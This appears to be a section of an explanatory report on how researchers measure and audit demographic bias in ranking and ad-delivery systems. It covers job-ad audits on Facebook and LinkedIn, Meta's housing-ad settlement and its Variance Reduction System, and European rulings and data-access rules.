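With randomised markers and counterfactual pairs, researchers choose the group markers themselves. For the other three designs, they need to know which group real people or items belong to, and platforms often lack this information. Many people don't want to disclose their race or religion, and the law may restrict what a company can collect. A common solution is to train a classifier to guess each person's group, for example from a surname and postcode, and count the guesses.

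Even an accurate classifier can give a misleading count. Suppose 20 of the 100 candidates in a list are women. If the classifier recognises 90% of the women and mistakes 10% of the men for women, it will count 18 + 8 = 26 women. A platform that knows these error rates can correct the count:

(0.26 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20

The platform has to measure a classifier's error rates on people whose group it knows, and those rates may vary between searches. A classifier that guesses gender from profiles may make different mistakes about nurses than about the general population. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running each search twice, once on the items whose groups are unknown and once on a separate pool whose groups are known. It then estimates the correction for the classifier's errors from the top results in the known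 pool, which should resemble the results being measured.

The researchers tested this on 97 queries and a collection of 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, using a pool of 10,000 articles whose groups were known. Their best method compares the whole distribution of the classifier's probabilities instead of only its final guesses. Compared with counting those guesses, it reduced the average error in a fairness score by 46% for gender, 38% for geographic location and 25% for the age of the topic. For topic age, a simpler correction did worse than counting. When they compared only two groups, such as articles about women and all other articles, the best method's advantage over counting was small and not statistically significant.

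The method may be less accurate for people than for Wikipedia articles. On a job site, the pool would contain only candidates who chose to disclose their group, and they may differ from those who didn't. Jaenich and colleagues did not model this difference, and their estimates come without a margin of error, so a platform couldn't tell whether a small gap was real.

These tests also score fairness against each group's share of the articles that assessors judged relevant. If the assessors undervalued articles about women, the target for women would be too low. A platform could then estimate women's share of its results perfectly and still conclude that an unfair ranking was fair.

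## What do audits of live platforms show, and can labels be blamed?

Outside auditors rarely see a platform's labels, so they have to infer the cause of a disparity from the platform's output, such as who received a job advert or where a candidate ranked. Biased labels can produce a disparity, but so can prices, an advertiser's choices, real differences in qualifications, or who was online that day. An audit is evidence about labels only if it rules out these other causes.

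Many of the most informative audits concern job adverts. Anyone can buy one, and the platform then reports who saw it, so researchers with a few thousand dollars can run experiments on the live system.

### How an advert finds its audience

An advertising system is a recommender in which the items pay for their place. The advertiser supplies the text, picture and budget and chooses an audience. Whenever someone in that audience opens the app, the platform holds an auction among the adverts competing for that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner on Facebook:

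total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Platforms base such predictions on how people responded to earlier adverts (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019), so clicks are labels here too.

Suppose, leaving aside the quality score, that an advertiser bids 20 cents per click for a science careers advert. Men click on it 1.4% of the time and women 1.8%, so 1,000 views by men are worth $2.80 and 1,000 views by women are worth $3.60. A clothes shop expects 1% of either group to click on its advert, but bids 25 cents for men and 40 cents for women because women spend more there. For the shop's advert, 1,000 views are therefore worth $2.50 for men and $4.00 for women. As a result, men see the careers advert and women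 see the clothes advert, even though women are more likely than men to click on the careers advert.

Suppose instead that the shop bids 25 cents for everyone, but the platform has learned from biased clicks and predicts that only 1.2% of women will click on the careers advert. The advert is then worth $2.40 for women and loses to the shop's $2.50. The advertiser's report looks the same as in the first case, even though prices caused that outcome and biased labels caused this one.

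### A careers advert that reached fewer women

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 191 countries. They aimed it at all adults, but it reached over 20% more men than women. The table uses figures from their 2018 working paper. The last column uses the paper's regression to show how much more Facebook suggested bidding for women than for men of the same age.

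| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Men's surplus | Click rate, men | Click rate, women | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 3 cents |
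| 55 and over | 401,925 | 329,924 | 22% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 8 cents |

Lambrecht and Tucker think the cause was price. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially young women, so an advert with the same maximum bid for everyone loses more of the auctions to reach women. The advertiser paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, which is consistent with this explanation because the price paid reflects only the auctions that the advert won.

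The suggested bids fit the explanation only roughly. The premium for women was small at ages 45 to 54, where men's surplus was large, and larger among older people, where the surplus was smaller. These estimates are imprecise, and Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on prices suggestive.

They reject the idea that the system had learned from women's lack of interest, because women who saw the advert clicked more often than men. But Facebook chose which women saw it. If the system underestimated women's interest, the advert would have won auctions only for the women who seemed most likely to click, which could explain their high click rate. High auction prices would have the same effect. The click rates are therefore evidence against a simple lack of interest among women, but the model could still have underestimated their interest.

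Lambrecht and Tucker tested whether the system had absorbed local prejudice. They compared countries using World Bank data on women's education, employment and legal equality, and found that the gender gap in delivery was not significantly related to any of these measures. This test would miss a bias that a single model applied in every country. The data also had large gaps. For example, the equality index covered only 42 countries, and the analysis treated the rest as scoring below the median.

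Smaller tests in the United States also found that men received more impressions than women on three other platforms. On Google's display network, 36% of impressions went to women, 51% to men and 13% to people of unknown gender. Women received 44% of impressions on Twitter and 14% on Instagram. Women clicked more than men on Google but less on Instagram, where their click rate of 0.27% amounts to about four clicks.

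An employer who wants to reach women and men equally can't easily buy a separate campaign for women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run one, Facebook rejected the advert because its rules don't let job advertisers exclude either gender.

### The same audience for every job

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by changing only the daily budget while keeping the advert and its target audience the same. As the budget rose from $1 to $50, men's share of the people shown the advert fell from over 55% to under 45%.

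The team then advertised 11 kinds of job to one audience at the same time, with the same budget and bidding strategy. Facebook reports the gender of an advert's viewers but not their race. The team therefore drew names from North Carolina's voter records, taking white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, and used viewers' locations to estimate their race.

The adverts reached very different people. The audience for lumber job adverts was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female and the audience for taxi job adverts was 75% Black. Audiences for housing adverts also differed by race, with the share of Black users ranging from 51% to over 72% depending on the advert.

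A general difference in the price of reaching men and women can't explain these contrasts. If women cost more to reach, every advert should lean towards men, but the cashier advert went mostly to women. The advertiser's targeting and the time of day can't explain the contrasts either. That leaves Facebook's predictions about who would respond to each advert. Those predictions may have been accurate, since more men than women may want logging jobs, and more may be qualified for them.

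To find out where the predictions came from, Ali and colleagues made pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square while the image data stayed in the file. Among all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the male-themed pictures and 45% for the female-themed ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. Since users couldn't have reacted differently to identical white squares, Facebook's software must have analysed the image data and matched it to an audience in advance.

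This experiment comes closer than the other advertising audits to showing that labels are to blame. A system that associates a picture with men or women must have learned to do so from something, and past clicks are an obvious possibility. But the experiment doesn't show what Facebook trained its software on, or whether the past clicks undervalued anyone. If men click more on pictures of bodybuilders, a model that learns this has learned their taste accurately.

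### Two employers, one kind of job

US law lets employers favour qualified people, so a platform that showed a job advert to more men than women could argue that more men had the right skills. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence with an audit in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised the same kind of job at two employers, one of which had a more male workforce than the other. Anyone qualified for one job should be about equally qualified for the other, so if the system considers only qualifications, women should make up a similar share of the audience for each advert.

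They ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three audiences per pair, and asked both platforms to find likely applicants.

| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women | Significant skew on Facebook | Significant skew on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, 98% men | Instacart, over 50% women | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
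| Software engineer | Nvidia, 19% women | Netflix, 35% women in technical jobs | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Sales associate | Car dealers, 18% women | Jewellery shops, 62% women | 3 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs |

On Facebook, the skew always matched the existing workforce, with relatively more women seeing the adverts for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweller. (The 98% for Domino's comes from a British pay report, although the drivers' jobs were in North Carolina.) When the researchers asked Facebook only to reach as many people as possible, the skew was smaller, though still significant in seven of nine runs. This suggests that asking for applicants increases the skew.

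Similar qualifications make it hard to defend the skew as a search for skilled workers, but men and women may still differ in their interest in each job. More women may have used Instacart as customers, or Netflix may have a better reputation among female engineers. Facebook's predictions could then be accurate without being related to anyone's ability to do the job. Imana and colleagues argue that such a skew may still be unlawful. This possibility matters when deciding whether labels are to blame, because clicks that accurately reflect interest could produce the same audience as clicks that reflect a stereotype about who drives for which company.

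The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than the table suggests. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location. But LinkedIn hid the location of 31% to 44% of impressions in the runs the paper details. In one driver run, women made up 49.2% of the known viewers for Domino's and 54.5% for Instacart. This gap is in the expected direction, but a test with so few viewers could reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more. Facebook's skew was clearly larger than any found on LinkedIn, but the test could have missed a skew of several points on LinkedIn.

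### Where candidates rank

Recruiters also look for candidates on resume search engines, where auditors can compare each person's rank with their profile. *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018) covers 855,000 candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, found through searches for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. The researchers inferred each candidate's gender and recorded the features a recruiter could see, such as education, experience, willingness to relocate, and how well the candidate's job title and skills matched the search.

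Women ranked slightly lower than men with the same visible features. The researchers also tested the sites with their own résumés and found no sign that the rankings used gender directly. But a model can learn a gender pattern without a gender field, as the Spotify podcast study showed. If recruiters had clicked on fewer women, the model could have learned to rank women lower through wording or career history. Or it could have used legitimate information that the researchers didn't have, such as how quickly candidates reply. The audit therefore makes direct use of gender unlikely, but it can't show whether the gap came from biased clicks or a missing variable.

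A more recent audit of LinkedIn's search for recruiters, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), found that minority groups were under-represented in the first few positions for many searches. A group that makes up 10% of suitable candidates can't hold exactly 10% of the first five places, so some of this is unavoidable in any single list, and a fair comparison has to cover many searches.

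The audit also followed rankings over several days, because a candidate who stays near the top for a week has more chances of being noticed than one who appears there once. Outsiders can learn little about LinkedIn's labels from such patterns, because they see only the final order, and the company has described a step that rearranges candidates by gender after the model has scored them.

### The dispute over LinkedIn's feed

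In November 2025, several women reported that LinkedIn showed their posts to many more people after they changed their profile gender to male. Some had also rewritten their profiles in language that people associate with men. LinkedIn replied that its feed doesn't use gender, age or race to decide who sees a post, and that unequal reach between two people's posts doesn't by itself show bias.

These reports are weak evidence. A post's reach varies greatly with its topic and timing, and people testing the site may post more often. A woman whose reach tripled is also more likely to write about it than one whose reach stayed the same. Women who changed their wording as well as their gender setting couldn't tell which change had mattered. A better test would recruit a large group in advance, switch the setting for a random half and count every result.

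If LinkedIn's reply is accurate, changing the setting alone should make no difference. But the feed could still treat women's posts unfairly, because readers may engage less with them, and a model trained on those reactions could learn to favour topics or a style of writing more common among men. The audit of Facebook's News Feed could compare rankings with users' own ratings of the posts, but nobody has published comparable ratings for LinkedIn.

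### What the US settlement changed at Meta

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over discrimination in housing adverts and settled the case at once. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. Because of the settlement, no court decided why the adverts had reached different groups.

According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page, Meta stopped offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience and built a Variance Reduction System (VRS). VRS compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it. For each group, it takes the share of all recent advert impressions that went to the eligible audience and the share of this advert's impressions:

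variance = ½ × the sum across groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but the advert goes to 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. VRS then raises or lowers the advert's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together. Meta uses people's stated gender and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

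The Justice Department later announced that the parties had agreed on targets and that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to keep variance to 10% or less by gender, and 81% by estimated race. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked the results, but Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the totals it used.

VRS corrects the audience after the model has made its predictions. It doesn't change those predictions or the clicks they are based on, so it can succeed whether the original skew came from labels, prices or real differences in interest.

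### An outside test of the remedy

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running adverts in identical pairs. They declared one copy to be a housing advert, which switches VRS on, and left the other undeclared. Because Meta requires advertisers to declare genuine housing adverts, they used six adverts for other things, such as hair care, golf, universities and insurance. They ran 36 pairs, half measured by race and half by gender.

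Without VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS, so there was little to correct.

This comparison makes VRS look somewhat better than it is. Outsiders can't see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts with VRS on, and those adverts will be close to their own average. The raw shares for the hair advert don't depend on this estimate, and they also show a clear effect. Black users made up 60% to 65% of its audience without VRS and 43% to 44% with it.

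The same advert reached 55% to 60% Black users when the researchers declared it as a job or credit advert. Meta extended VRS to these categories voluntarily, without the settlement's legal targets, and the test suggests that the correction is weaker there. This test used only one advert and three audiences, so it doesn't establish how job adverts fare in general.

Adverts with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests of the hair advert, both groups being compared saw less of it. The shares became more equal partly because fewer people saw the advert.

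The settlement's targets allow this because they count impressions, not people. If an advert reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, each gender gets half the impressions and the variance can be zero. The targets also give every advert equal weight. Among about 33,000 political adverts that Imana and colleagues used as a guide, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. A company could therefore meet the 81% target for race without correcting the largest adverts, which make up most of what people see. The researchers don't show that Meta did this.

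They also tested a simpler method, dividing each $20 budget equally among four campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The split campaigns generally reached more people in every group than a single campaign with VRS. The rule that blocked Lambrecht and Tucker's women-only campaign usually prevents employers from doing this themselves, but Meta could do it for them.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

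In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by gender in how it showed job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. In October, France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, found that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision.

Both cases relied on test adverts for various jobs, which the campaign group Global Witness had placed on Facebook without targeting them by gender. As in Ali and colleagues' study, Facebook showed adverts for stereotypically male jobs mostly to men and those for stereotypically female jobs mostly to women.

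These decisions matter more for Meta's responsibility than for whether labels are to blame. Indirect discrimination concerns the effect of a practice, so a complainant doesn't have to prove that the company intended the effect or that a model learned it from biased clicks, though the company can try to justify the practice. A finding against Meta is therefore compatible with any of the causes that the audits leave open. Neither body can itself force Meta to change its system, but a court may take their findings into account.

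### What an auditor would need to see

To trace a disparity to labels, an auditor would need records from several stages of the system. If a job advert reached too few women, for example, the auditor could check each possible cause in turn.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Auctions the advert lost for women and for men | All competing bids and total values |
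| Wrong predictions | Predicted and actual click rates, by gender | Predictions, and clicks from users chosen at random |
| Biased clicks | Clicks and considered choices about the same adverts | Training labels, and a survey or an experiment |
| A later correction | Delivery with the correction on and off | Scores before and after each step |

The random sample matters because ordinary click records cover only the people the system chose to show the advert. Suppose the platform shows the careers advert to 100,000 random women and 1.8% click, although the model predicted 1.2%. The model underestimates their interest. If 1.2% click, the prediction is right, but the clicks may not reflect what the women want. An auditor can't check that from platform logs alone, but could ask the women which jobs interest them, or vary the picture and wording to see whether a stereotyped advert puts them off.

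To find out how much the labels contributed, the auditor could then train the same model on different labels, such as completed applications instead of clicks, and rerun past auctions with the new predictions. The rerun would hold prices and audiences fixed, so any change in the share of women among people shown the ad would come from the labels. The result would be an estimate, because rivals might bid differently in response to the new predictions.

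Approved researchers can now request some of these records under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It gives them a right to request non-public data from very large platforms, including Facebook and LinkedIn, to study systemic risks such as discrimination. Detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 give examples of what researchers may request, including the content individual users saw and how they engaged with it, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of platforms' own tests.

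A national regulator decides on each request, and a platform can ask for changes if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. The law provides access to data but no general right to retrain a company's model or change what its users see. An auditor might therefore obtain the click records but still depend on the platform for a random sample of impressions.

The United States had no equivalent federal right when the European rules took effect. Researchers there have mostly relied on adverts that anyone can buy. The 2021 audit of Facebook and LinkedIn cost close to $5,000 in adverts and took several months to prepare. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms report viewers' demographics with formal privacy protection and offer auditors a discount. A discount would give auditors larger samples and could settle whether LinkedIn's small gaps are real. To learn what caused the gaps,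 auditors would still need the platform's predictions and auction records. In their evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues propose giving official reviewers protected access to the system's total-value calculations, access that Guidehouse did not have.
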